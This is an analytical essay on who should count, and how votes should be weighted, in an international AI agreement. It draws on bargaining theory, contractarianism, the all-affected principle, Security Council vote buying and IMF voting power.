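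If two states are about to sign a deal worth 40 units to each, and an adviser finds another worth 50 to each, both have a reason to listen, whatever they think about justice. Hanson accepts that they will still compete over which efficient deal to choose. Unlike preference utilitarians, who think it right to give everyone more of what they want, he doesn't claim that the result is morally good. He suspects that many people resist dealism because they like to pretend that morality matters more to them than it does.

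Weighting nations by bargaining power is attractive in AI negotiations because powerful governments will probably ignore an adviser who tells them to give up their advantages, but they might listen to one who shows them how to avoid a shared disaster.

Hanson's friend and fellow economist Bryan Caplan raised four objections on the Econlib blog in 2012. He argued that nobody had adopted the unconventional deals Hanson had proposed over the decades, and that people often have better ways to get what they want, including persuasion, moralising, trickery and bullying. Some people, he wrote, are bad at making deals but good at moralising. Catholics would be baffled if the Pope tried to bargain with them over abortion, but millions listen when he calls it wrong. Caplan's last objection was that some situations don't suit deals. Offering money to an angry drunk is likely to make him angrier, so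 it's better to apologise.

Caplan also suspected that dealism was a moral view in disguise, and that Hanson really thought it wrong to break agreements or to fight someone who offers a reasonable deal.

In his reply, *What Is Econ Advice?*, Hanson said people make many deals without spelling them out. Someone who asks to cut into a queue, for instance, offers deference and a future favour in return. He admitted that much of his work didn't directly promote particular deals, but said his research on prediction markets had led some companies to make changes that benefited everyone involved. He offered to bet that at least 25% of economists would choose "deals" over "morals" or "showing off" as the best description of policy recommendations. Caplan answered that he expected about 80% to choose it from that list, but only because the list left out other popular answers.

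Hanson's record as a salesman has little bearing on an AI treaty. Caplan's point about bullying matters more, because a state that can get what it wants by force may not need a deal. Caplan also suspects that dealism contains a hidden moral claim. It needs one if it is meant to justify the terms that the parties reach, rather than only describe what advisers can usefully do, and its defenders would then have to explain why people with more to offer should get more.

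Wei Dai, a writer on the forum LessWrong, suggested in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* that Hanson's approach might be a way to take everyone's preferences into account, including those of people who don't yet exist. In the 2010 discussion of the post, he asked Hanson why a view based on deals would give any weight to animals, or to people with little to offer in return. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided, and that those with little to offer may get little. They may still count for something if others with something to offer care about them.

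Hanson added that the best deals look much like maximising a weighted average of everyone's utility. Another participant objected that this amounts to "might-is-right" if the weights depend on what each party can offer or threaten. The objection is fair against dealism as a theory of what ought to happen, because these weights, like those implied by Nash's solution, come from bargaining strength.

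The author of the blog Bayesian Investor, who is sympathetic to dealism and treats it as a moral system, accepts that it gives us only tiny incentives to consider most animals or people born millions of years from now. The author also says that dealism offered no way to free enslaved people in 1800 if they lacked the influence to bargain their way out, but doubts that any other moral system would have persuaded slaveowners to free them either. That may be right, but it doesn't make slavery any less wrong, and a dealist who makes no moral claims has no grounds for saying that it does.

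### How much weight is enough

The arguments about participation and compliance, like the practical case for respecting fallbacks, justify giving a powerful state only enough weight to keep it in the agreement and following the rules, not all the weight it could win by hard bargaining. That amount depends on the agreement's other terms. A powerful state may accept less weight if the agreement narrows the body's authority, compensates members that lose votes or makes it easy to leave.

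A state that mainly fears being outvoted needs only enough votes to block decisions. Under a two-thirds rule, that is just over a third of the votes. A state with 52% can also pass any decision that requires a simple majority, even if every other state objects, and its fear of being outvoted doesn't justify giving it that power.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck make this narrower case in *Limiting liberal intrusion to save inclusion in the Liberal International Order*, arguing that states vital to solving global problems should have more power to avoid the outcomes of international institutions. Their earlier work gives some support to the idea that blocking power matters. In *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation* (2024), they used twelve case studies to show that blocking power affects how dissatisfied powers choose to challenge an institution.

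The case for extra weight is stronger when a veto isn't enough. A veto protects the United States from unwelcome limits if a treaty lets members train any AI system that the governing body hasn't prohibited. But if the treaty bans large systems unless the body approves them, the other members can stop an American project by withholding approval. Washington faced a similar problem in Intelsat, where its partners could have delayed the satellites by refusing to agree, and the 60-day rule gave it a way around them. A state that could otherwise act alone may reasonably ask for some power to get things approved.

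Weaker states also need a reason to join, and one common safeguard is the right to leave. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report that 41% of organisations that decide by unanimity have an exit clause in their founding treaty, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per state and 77% of those that weight votes. When the IMF was founded, an adviser to the US State Department observed that the small countries' right to withdraw would act as a brake on the large ones.

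A conference draft of the underlying study, *Insuring the weak*, covers 264 organisations and doesn't claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders choose both at the same time. It does explain why the two might go together. Suppose a weak state gains 20 units from membership and would lose 10 if it broke the treaty by walking out. Once it has joined, the strong members can change policy at its expense, up to the point where it would rather leave:

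| Weak state's protection | Most that the strong can take | What the weak state ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | −10 |
| A free right to leave | 20 | 0 |
| A veto | 0 | 20 |

A weak state that foresees the first row won't join. The strong members would rather offer an exit clause than a veto, because an exit clause lets them keep more of the gains.

The right to leave guarantees a weak state only what it could get outside the organisation. That may be worth a lot in a lending organisation, where a country that leaves can avoid conditions it dislikes. It's worth less in an AI agreement, because a country that withdraws is still exposed to cyberattacks, job losses or accidents caused by systems that other countries build.

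Strong states can use exit clauses too, and their departure does more damage. Daßler and colleagues warn that declining powers have begun to use their vetoes and exit rights to extort concessions from organisations or sabotage them. They suggest granting major powers special privileges to keep them in and imposing special penalties if they leave.

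## Who is counted and who is left out

The right to leave an agreement protects only the governments that have joined it. An agreement on AI will also affect people who lack this protection, either because their country wasn't invited or because no negotiator represents them. It helps to distinguish the people who bargain, the people the bargainers care about, and the people the decision affects.

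Nash's formula includes the welfare of people outside the talks only through the utility of bargainers who care about them. Hanson's dealism has the same limit.

If states care even a little about outsiders, that can be enough to prevent a catastrophe abroad, but it can still allow serious harm. For example, two states might be choosing between two deals on AI. The fast deal gives each state 50 units of welfare but takes *h* units from outsiders. The careful deal gives each state 40 and takes nothing from outsiders. Total welfare is higher under the careful deal whenever *h* is above 20. But if each state counts a loss to outsiders at one twentieth of a loss to itself, it will give up the fast deal only when *h* is above 200. If *h* is 150, the states will choose the fast deal, which leaves the world 130 units worse off than the careful deal would.

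### Gauthier's bargain and the people outside it

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The parties to his bargain may care only about themselves, but they accept moral limits because they benefit from cooperation and because others will refuse to cooperate with anyone who ignores those limits. Unlike Rawls's parties, who choose principles without knowing who they will be, Gauthier's know who they are and what they have to offer.

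Gauthier did restrict what bargainers could bring to the "initial bargaining position", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it. Roughly, nobody may gain an advantage by making a future partner worse off than if the two had never met. This would rule out the threat that state A used to get 65 of the 100 units in the earlier example, so it partly answers Rawls's objection to threats.

The restriction protects only potential partners, though. Suppose a strong state can earn 5 units a year by trading with a weak neighbour, or 8 by seizing its mines, which would cost the neighbour 100. If the neighbour could do 4 units of damage in return, seizing the mines would be worth only 4, so the strong state would trade. If the neighbour can't fight back, a selfish state does better by taking the mines, and Gauthier's theory gives it no reason to stop. The neighbour's loss of 100 doesn't affect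 the strong state's choice in either case.

Bargaining leaves out those who have nothing to bargain with. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, calls it a misunderstanding to blame their inability to sign contracts, because modern versions of the theory rely on a purely hypothetical agreement. We can ask what a small child or a comatose patient would accept. But even if a hen could negotiate, it would have nothing to offer the farmer that the farmer couldn't already take.

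Gauthier expected people who cooperate on fair terms to grow fond of each other, and that seems true of many people. But this fondness helps least where there is no cooperation. He was also trying to explain why someone who cares about nobody should behave decently, which is a harder question than most moral philosophers try to answer. Even if he succeeded, he would have shown what the strong have reason to do for themselves, and a decision can meet that standard while doing great harm to everyone else.

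### States and citizens without a voice

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a world government. It favours a coalition of democracies that gives non-member countries major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Otherwise, it warns, those countries might steal the AI models, cut corners on safety or attack.

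That is a good reason to reassure a nuclear power, but a much weaker one to reassure Malawi, which could do none of these things on a scale that would worry the coalition. Forethought also thinks it desirable for everyone to benefit. That reason covers Malawi, but it depends on the members' goodwill.

Proxies and legal limits are alternatives to relying on goodwill, but neither has served the Marshall Islands well. In 1947 the United Nations made the United States trustee of the islands, with a duty to protect the inhabitants' health. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests there between 1946 and 1958. The islanders had not chosen their trustee and could not dismiss it. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then independent, brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states over their failure to negotiate disarmament. Six of those states had not accepted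 the court's jurisdiction, so the cases against them did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the other three cases without considering their merits.

Giving every state a seat would still leave out many people, because some governments don't answer to their citizens. A regime might rule 100 million people but look after only one million of them. If an AI surveillance system would benefit each of the favoured million by 2 units and harm each of the others by 1, the regime will vote for it, although the country as a whole loses 97 million units. If votes are weighted by population, the 99 million people harmed by the system add to the weight of the regime's vote.

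Exiles and human rights groups can speak up for those people, but nobody inside the country can appoint or remove these advocates. Human rights treaties limit what the regime may do, but they mostly rely on the regime itself to comply.

The US Constitution of 1787 shows how counting people can work against them. Each state got seats in the House of Representatives in proportion to its free population plus three fifths of its enslaved population. Enslaved people could not vote, so the extra seats went to politicians who answered to free voters, many of them slaveholders. The 1790 census found about 455,000 free people and 293,000 enslaved people in Virginia. Massachusetts, which then included Maine, had about 475,000 people, all free. At one seat for every 33,000 people counted, Virginia got 19 seats and Massachusetts got 14.

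| How much each enslaved person counted | Virginia's seats |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 13 |
| Three fifths | 19 |
| In full | 22 |

A higher fraction than three-fifths would have been worse for enslaved people, though readers today often take the fraction as a measure of how little the framers valued them. It would have given slaveholding states more votes to defend slavery and more say in choosing presidents, since each state has as many presidential electors as seats in Congress.

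A dictator may share the public's interest in some things, such as preventing an AI disaster that would kill them all. In those cases, weighting the government's vote by population does some good. An unelected government's weight should depend on how closely its votes follow its people's interests.

### Future people, animals and AI systems

People who don't exist yet may be by far the largest group that an AI agreement affects. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, argues that the expected future population is enormous even on conservative estimates. These people have no bargaining power, because they can't trade with us or threaten us.

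Gauthier replied that generations overlap. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, gives the example of a family. Your daughter will look after you in old age only if she can count on your nephew, who is not yet born, to look after her. He will do so only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If care would cost you more than that, you gain by saving the money for him, even if you will never meet.

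The philosopher Joseph Heath modelled this as a repeated game and concluded that no generation can profit by ruining things for later ones. Arrhenius disagrees, and builds a simple version of the game to show why. At any time, four people of different ages share a cornfield, and each lives through four periods. If all goes well, everyone earns 27 units over a lifetime. If the people alive today used a fertiliser that eventually destroyed the soil for good, cooperation would have a known end. The last generation would have no reason to cooperate, so neither would the one before it, and so on back to the present, leaving everyone alive today worse off.

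But the fertiliser might ruin the soil for only one period, the fifth. Later generations would then still do better by cooperating than by refusing, so they couldn't credibly threaten to punish anyone by refusing. The bargain would therefore hold, even though on Arrhenius's figures the four people alive at the start gain 10 units between them over their lifetimes and the next four lose 18. An AI agreement that used up something recoverable, such as public trust or a lead in safety research, could work the same way. Gustafsson and Mogensen acknowledge in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that versions of the social contract that put the parties behind a veil of ignorance also have trouble with future generations, and they offer a solution.

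Parents' love for their children extends two or three generations ahead, and some people also care about the more distant future. Governments have also tried appointing proxies to represent future people. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but let the post lapse after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and the people the commissioner represented could not object. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that such arrangements don't amount to participation, because the people represented can't authorise the person who speaks for them. He grants that the arrangements may still lead to morally better decisions.

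Animals are in a similar position. According to the teaching notes *Contractualism on animals*, self-interested rational agents who draw up the rules will not agree to give animals basic rights. An agreement that helped companies use AI to run crowded fish farms more cheaply could benefit every signatory. Many countries have anti-cruelty laws because many people care about animals, but these laws protect animals only as far as voters want. From 1992, the Swiss canton of Zurich had a public lawyer who represented animals in cruelty cases. In 2010, about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton one, and Zurich soon abolished the post.

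Nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious. If some are or will be, their power to bargain may have little to do with their capacity to suffer. A system that feels nothing could have a lot to offer and bargain effectively, while a conscious system under its developer's complete control would get nothing. Some systems could speak for themselves, which animals can't. But developers shape what their systems say, so a system's claim to be content is weak evidence that it is.

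Giving such systems votes could make matters worse. Forethought warns that if a joint AGI project allotted votes by population, counting both biological and digital citizens, the country that grew fastest could take control. A government that ran a billion copies of an obedient AI system and counted each as a citizen would gain votes much as Virginia did. Forethought would prevent this by fixing each country's votes in advance, but then new beings would add nothing to any country's count, even if they did have interests. Laws against mistreatment would protect them without giving anyone extra votes, as long as legislators could agree on what counts as mistreatment and didn't repeal the laws when they became expensive.

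### What a tonne of carbon costs, and to whom

In climate policy, US officials have put a dollar figure on the difference between counting everyone and counting only their own citizens. The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted harm across the world, while the first Trump administration counted only harm inside the United States. The US Government Accountability Office compared the two in 2020 at the same 3% discount rate, and the global figure was about $50 a tonne and the domestic figure about $7.

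On those numbers, a regulation that costs Americans $20 for every tonne it prevents would fail a cost-benefit test if officials counted only domestic harm, even though it would leave the world $30 better off per tonne. They would be using the same climate science as officials who counted global harm, but leaving out about six sevenths of the damage.

A government owes its own citizens more than it owes foreigners, which is a reasonable argument for at least looking at the domestic figure. But $7 probably understates even the American interest. The estimate captures little of the harm that would reach the United States through trade, migration and conflict abroad, and it leaves out the chance that American cuts would persuade other countries to make their own. Bargaining can help here, because countries that each ignore the harm they do to the others can all gain from a treaty. It helps least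 when a country is badly exposed and has few emissions to cut in return, as is the case for many small islands.

The discount rate sets how much less a dollar of harm counts for each year it is delayed. It therefore affects how much future people count, just as the choice between domestic and global harm affects how much foreigners count. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the global harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%. Discounting is partly justified because people in the future will probably be richer, in which case a dollar will matter less to them. In 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on the harm from these emissions unless the law required it.

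Even when a calculation includes everyone, someone has to decide how much each person counts. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If a climate model maximises world welfare on this assumption, its solution will include enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Many climate economists, including William Nordhaus in his regional model RICE, avoided this by using Negishi weights, named after Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. The less an extra dollar is worth to a person, the larger that person's weight, so the rich get the largest weights.

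In a common version, an extra dollar is worth 1/*c* to someone who consumes *c* dollars a year. The Negishi weight is proportional to *c*, which cancels this out, so a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. A person who consumes $50,000 a year gets 25 times the weight of a person who consumes $2,000, so a policy that saves the richer person $100 and costs the poorer one $90 counts as an improvement. Without the weights, the poorer person's loss would count for more than 22 times the richer person's gain.

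Modellers used these weights because they sensibly wanted to study climate policy without attaching a programme of redistribution that no rich country would accept. The weights are a useful guide to what governments might agree on, but a poor measure of welfare because, like the weights implied by Nash's solution, they build existing advantages into the answer. An AI body that compared costs and benefits in dollars would be using similar weights, perhaps without noticing. It would count the loss of a call-centre job in Manila as a fraction of the loss of one in Boston because the wage is lower.

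### A say for everyone affected

Many democratic theorists would start from the people affected rather than from those with power. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, imagines the US government holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test in the Nevada desert would reach only Americans, while fallout from a test near the Mexican border would reach only Mexicans. Every American can vote but none of the Mexicans can, and the voters choose the border. He also gives a real case, the Barsebäck nuclear plant in southern Sweden. Swedish politicians chose the site, just across the water from Copenhagen, and Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

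Applying the principle requires deciding who is affected, and the political theorist Frederick Whelan thought this led to an infinite regress. If democracy requires a vote on who is affected, somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote, and so on. Arrhenius replies that who is affected is a question of fact and moral theory, so voting to find out makes as little sense as voting to find out whether democracy is a good idea.

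A second difficulty goes deeper, because the people affected may depend on which option wins. Arrhenius illustrates an objection by the philosopher David Miller with two groups, X and Y:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |

Arrhenius argues that Y is affected whichever policy X chooses, because Y has 10 units at stake in the choice. On this view, we can tell whether Y should have a vote before we know the result, even though nothing happens to Y under policy 2. This seems right, because X alone would choose policy 1, which produces a total of 0 instead of 5.

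Counting everyone affected by a decision works only once somebody has fixed the list of options. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that almost any decision has countless alternatives, each of which would have affected different people. Money spent on a data centre, for example, could have paid for malaria nets. He concluded that in principle nearly everyone should have a vote on nearly everything. Lagerspetz thinks this defeats the purpose of the principle, which was to draw boundaries. Arrhenius would count only the options actually up for decision and adjust people's influence to the probability that their interests are at stake. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that we cannot settle who decides without also settling where the decision applies and which issues are on the agenda.

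Arrhenius's use of probabilities is the most workable of these suggestions, but it has a weakness when applied to AI, because somebody has to estimate the probabilities. A government that considers its new AI system safe will conclude that foreigners have almost nothing at stake and need almost no say. If it is wrong about the risk, it will have wrongly excluded the people who might have corrected it.

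A simple response is to include too many people rather than too few, but the extra voters can outvote the people affected. Goodin thought this response harmless. If a decision affects a thousand people, and a million others vote on it with nothing at stake, he expected the million to split at random and cancel out. But a random split of a million votes typically leaves a gap of about a thousand between the two sides, so a thousand affected people who all agreed would still lose about 16% of the time. If the million leaned 51 to 49 against them, perhaps out of prejudice, they would lose by about 19,000 votes. Lagerspetz argues more generally that outsiders often vote on the basis of trivial interests, mistakes or disapproval of how others live.

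People can have a say without having a vote, however. Arrhenius allows for vetoes, a right to make proposals or a right to take part in the discussion, and some theorists would give people more votes the more they have at stake. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) denies that being affected by a decision settles who should make it. A hiring decision matters enormously to the job applicants, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Being affected matters more to how the decision should be made, since those in charge should usually take affected people's interests into account. This weaker principle at least covers infants, animals and future people, who couldn't use a vote. But it leaves the decision with whoever already has the power to make it, and a promise to consider someone's interests is hard to check.

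### One ruler, a hundred million people, eight billion people

Forethought's note argues that, for the long-term future, a world democracy might be little better than a coalition of democracies, which is a reason to worry less about a narrow membership. Most beings with moral status are future people, animals or digital minds, and neither arrangement would represent them. Also, going from a single ruler to a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it only about tenfold.

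The arithmetic is about right. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of the note with footnotes, names the eight countries most likely to take part: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Around 750 million people live in them, so including everyone in the world would multiply the number of people included by about eleven.

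Counting in multiples of ten makes sense only if each tenfold increase is worth about the same. The note's case for this is that a wider range of moral views makes it likelier that some of the people in charge are thoughtful. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* works this out in more detail. It supposes that a few people would, on reflection, reach the correct moral view and devote most of their resources to it. If most others don't much mind what happens in distant parts of the universe, even one such person with a share of power could do enormous good there. If a fraction *p* of people are like this, the chance that a random group of *N* contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>:

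| People who share power | If 1 person in 10,000 is like this | If 1 in a million is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 8 | 0.08% | 0.0008% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Nearly all the gain from adding people comes early. Allowing for other effects, Forethought puts the best number between 10,000 and a million, though it stresses that these figures rest on guesses and suspects the optimum is higher. The model therefore supports the claim that going from a hundred million people to eight billion adds little, but it implies the same about going from one million to a hundred million, which makes the "eight orders of magnitude" misleading.

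The bigger problem is that the model counts people who hold power, while the note counts people whose government is in the coalition. If eight governments each cast one vote, the relevant row of the table may be closer to 8 than to 100 million. A moral view held by one citizen in 10,000 will rarely become any government's policy. Democracies sometimes respond to determined minorities, so the second row is too pessimistic, but the 750 million citizens are certainly not 750 million independent chances. Forethought recognises part of this problem, saying that people who gain power together will tend to be much more alike than people chosen at random.

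The note makes a similar assumption when it argues that several governments are safer than one. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to seize control, and four would have to conspire, it puts the risk at 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. That figure is right if the four leaders' intentions are independent. If there is also a 5% chance of a crisis that would tempt all four at once, the risk is above 5%. This is still much lower than 20%, so the argument for sharing power among several governments still holds.

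Neither arrangement gives animals a vote, but the two could differ in how many people sympathetic to animals hold power. India, which has more vegetarians than any other country, is not among the eight. Forethought's essay also shows how weak sympathy could add up. If each person values a shared cause, such as animal welfare, at only a thousandth of what they value for themselves, no one will fund it alone, but a binding agreement among a thousand or more people could make all of them better off by their own standards. This favours almost any broad group over a single ruler, so animals and other unrepresented beings are affected by which people hold power.

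John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues for including everyone as a hedge, because a wrong moral theory is less likely to take over completely if every theory is represented. Whether this works depends as much on the decision rule as on who is included. Under simple majority rule, a view with 1% support can lose every vote, however many people take part.

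Forethought's argument is weakest on the interests of people alive now. They would bear the job losses, accidents and attacks that a bad decision might cause, whatever their moral views. If we count people instead of multiples of ten, the first step brings in about 750 million and the second more than seven billion. Forethought limits its claim to the long-term future and treats its conclusions as tentative. It also has practical grounds for a smaller coalition. The United States would probably refuse to give up so much power to a world democracy, and Forethought fears that including every country would raise the risk of authoritarian rule. These are serious reasons to leave most of the world out of the vote, but they don't show that the people left out would lose little.

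## How a power-weighted majority can approve a harmful practice

A vote can do great harm even when every affected government takes part and votes honestly for what is best for its own citizens. Imagine three states. A has 3 million people and 52% of the votes, B has 2 million people and 30%, and C has 10 million people and 18%. Votes are allocated by computing power and money, so C has the fewest even though it has two thirds of the people. A proposal passes if it wins more than half of the votes.

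The states vote on three proposals:

- Proposal 1 would let A's developers deploy a risky AI system whose failures would mostly hurt people in C.
- Proposal 2 would open all three markets to AI services that replace the office work B sells abroad.
- Proposal 3 would make developers pass a shared safety test before they release a large system.

The table shows what each proposal is worth to each person, in units of welfare, and to all 15 million people together.

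| | Each person in A | Each person in B | Each person in C | Total | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1: risky deployment | +2 | +1 | −3 | −22 million | 82% | Passes |
| Proposal 2: open markets | +0.1 | −4 | +0.1 | −6.7 million | 70% | Passes |
| Proposal 3: safety test | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | +10.5 million | 48% | Fails |

Proposal 1 passes although it hurts two thirds of the people. A gains 6 million units and B gains 2 million, but C loses 30 million and has too few votes to stop it.

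Proposal 2 passes because the vote doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. The 13 million people in A and C gain a tenth of a unit each, or 1.3 million units in all, while the 2 million people in B lose 4 units each, or 8 million in all. Each person in B loses 40 times as much as each person in A or C gains. C, the weakest state, is on the winning side here, so the harm doesn't always fall on the weakest state.

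Proposal 3 fails because A would lose 1.5 million units from a test that mostly protects other people. B and C would gain 12 million.

A has 52% of the vote, so every result follows A's interests. Giving each state one vote would correct only one of those results. The safety test would pass by two to one, but so would both harmful proposals. Unequal weights make it easier to ignore C, but any rule that counts only yes and no votes can let states with small gains outvote states with large losses.

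States sometimes pay each other to prevent outcomes like this, but such deals favour those who can afford them. C stands to lose 30 million units from the deployment and A to gain only 6 million, so if a dollar were worth one unit of welfare in both states, C could pay A to drop it and both would be better off. B and C could likewise pay A to accept the safety test. But suppose a dollar is worth one unit in A and six in C, which is poorer. A would want at least $6 million to give up the deployment, and paying that would reduce welfare in C by 36 million units, more than the deployment itself would. If C could pay, A would also have a reason to propose harmful systems it didn't want, so that C would pay to stop them.

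### Leaders who gain when their people lose

The example also assumes that each government represents its people. Suppose C has an unelected ruler, and A wants his vote for Proposal 1. Compensating the people of C would take 30 million units, far more than A and B gain together. But a ruler who cares only about a thousand relatives and officials might accept 10 units for each of them, or 10,000 in all. Every state would then vote for the deployment, and it would still leave the 15 million people about 22 million units worse off in total. A unanimous vote of governments is therefore weak evidence that a proposal does no harm.

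A democracy's average gain can obscure a similar conflict among its citizens. Suppose 30,000 shareholders of an AI company in A would gain 299 units each from the deployment, and everyone else in A would lose 1. A would still gain an average of 2 units per person, although 99% of its citizens would be worse off. A's vote would then depend on how well the shareholders lobby.

Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, a Cold War ally of the United States who ruled from 1965 to 1997, shows the harm this can do. In 1982 Erwin Blumenthal, a German central banker whom the IMF had sent to help run Zaire's central bank, warned that corruption left creditors no prospect of repayment. The IMF approved several more loans over the next five years. Zaire's government had a strong incentive to accept them, because it received the money and its citizens would inherit the debt. When Mobutu fell, the country owed its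 various creditors more than $10 billion.

### Buying votes with aid

A government that lacks the votes it needs can try to buy them. The United Nations Security Council is a good place to look for evidence of this, because ten of its fifteen members serve fixed two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. If aid to a country rises when its term begins and falls when the term ends, the seat is a likely reason.

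In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found this pattern in aid to developing countries. They compared the aid each country received when it was on the council with the aid it received when it was not, using American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it sat on the council.

The extra aid could have more innocent explanations. A seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country might win both aid and a seat because it was becoming more prominent. To test these explanations, Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members got essentially no extra American aid in quiet years, but nearly 170% more in the busiest ones. Growing prominence can't easily explain this difference, because countries start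 campaigning for seats years ahead and can't know whether a war will break out during their term. Aid also fell back soon after members left the Council, which we wouldn't expect if donors had simply learned about their needs.

The evidence on UN aid is weaker. That aid rose by 8% on average, which could easily be chance, but by about 53% in the busiest years. Most of the effect came from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

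Kuziemko and Werker tracked payments rather than votes, so they couldn't show that the money changed how anyone voted. They also mention that the votes may not have been worth paying for, since one measure of voting power gives each temporary member less than 0.2% of the power in the council and each of the five permanent members 19.6%. But a resolution needs nine votes, and a government preparing for war may want a large majority to make the war look legitimate. Threats can also work. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

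*Buying Votes and International Organizations* uses council members' voting records from 1960 to 2015. It argues that the United States rewards governments openly, with its own aid, when American voters like them, but rewards them through the IMF, where fewer people will notice, when voters are more suspicious. If so, a government with a large share of votes in one organisation can use that share to help win votes in another, where each member casts only one.

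Giving every member one vote therefore doesn't prevent vote buying. It may even encourage it, since A has no need to buy votes when weighting gives it 52%. Buying a vote isn't always corrupt, though. If the payment reaches the people who would bear the loss and is large enough to make up for it, it is simply compensation.

### What 16.49% of the votes can do

The IMF is the best-studied organisation in which money buys votes openly. Each of its 191 members gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5% of the total. The rest depend on a member's quota, the sum it subscribes to the Fund. A formula agreed in 2008 guides each member's share of the quotas:

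(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)<sup>0.95</sup>

Openness measures a country's payments to and from the rest of the world, and variability measures how much its foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly narrows the gaps between countries, so one that scores 100 times as high as another gets about 79 times the quota. Variability comes closest to measuring a country's stake, because a country with unsteady earnings is more likely to need a loan. The formula doesn't include population, and Belgium has half as many votes as India with less than 1% as many people.

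Governments bargain over IMF quotas and treat the formula as a guide. The resulting quotas give the United States 16.49% of the votes, enough to veto major decisions that need 85%. Most everyday decisions, including loans to particular countries, need only 50%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025).

The Banzhaf index, as Petróczy calculated it, gives the United States and five other members these shares of voting power at the two thresholds:

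| | United States | Japan | China | India | Brazil | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 2.63% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Share of power at 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 2.43% | 2.05% | 0.05% |
| Share of power at 85% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% | 2.58% | 0.09% |

At the 50% threshold, the United States has considerably more power than its share of the votes, and the other large members have slightly less. At 85%, the index misleadingly gives the United States, Japan and China equal power, although only the United States has a veto. Without Japan, the other members still hold nearly 94% of the votes and can pass anything.

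Petróczy finds that power would match votes most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States would have 16.93% of the power, but only about a quarter of all possible groups of members could pass a proposal. Matching power to votes more closely would be an improvement only if the votes were fairly distributed, which the index doesn't measure.

The IMF is less lopsided than the three-state example, because no member can pass anything alone. The 85% rule makes it easier to block a good measure, as A blocked the safety test, than to force a bad one through. But loans need only a majority of the votes, and the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) holds about 41%, so it needs the support of only a few other members to approve one. The Fund's Executive Board rarely takes formal votes, as Forethought notes, but its members know which side would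 win if it did.

### What votes cost, and where the money goes

*The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) provides the most complete evidence so far on whether institutions controlled by rich members send money to countries friendly to them. It covers more than 60 organisations from 1920 to 2024, including the League of Nations, the UN and its agencies, the IMF, the World Bank, the European Union and eleven regional development banks. For each organisation, Druschke and Nievas examined who paid, who held the votes and who received the money. They copied many of the older figures by hand from printed reports.

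When countries are ranked by income per person and divided into five groups with equal populations, 1% of the IMF's votes costs the poorest group about 26 times as large a share of its GDP as it costs the richest. At the World Bank the ratio is about 21. The richest group holds close to 70% of the IMF's votes, and a citizen of a rich country has about 14 times the voting power of a citizen of a poorer one.

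The figure of 26 is less bad than it sounds, because a vote costs every member the same number of dollars and so takes a bigger share of a smaller economy. Druschke and Nievas also show that poor countries have paid in more relative to their GDP, which they call an "exploitation of the poor by the rich". But since money buys votes at a fixed price, those countries also have more votes relative to their GDP. Some earlier research that Petróczy reviews also found that developing countries often look over-represented by the Fund's own economic measures. Developing countries have a much stronger case if we compare votes with population instead of economic size, and the relevant figure is then the 14-fold gap.

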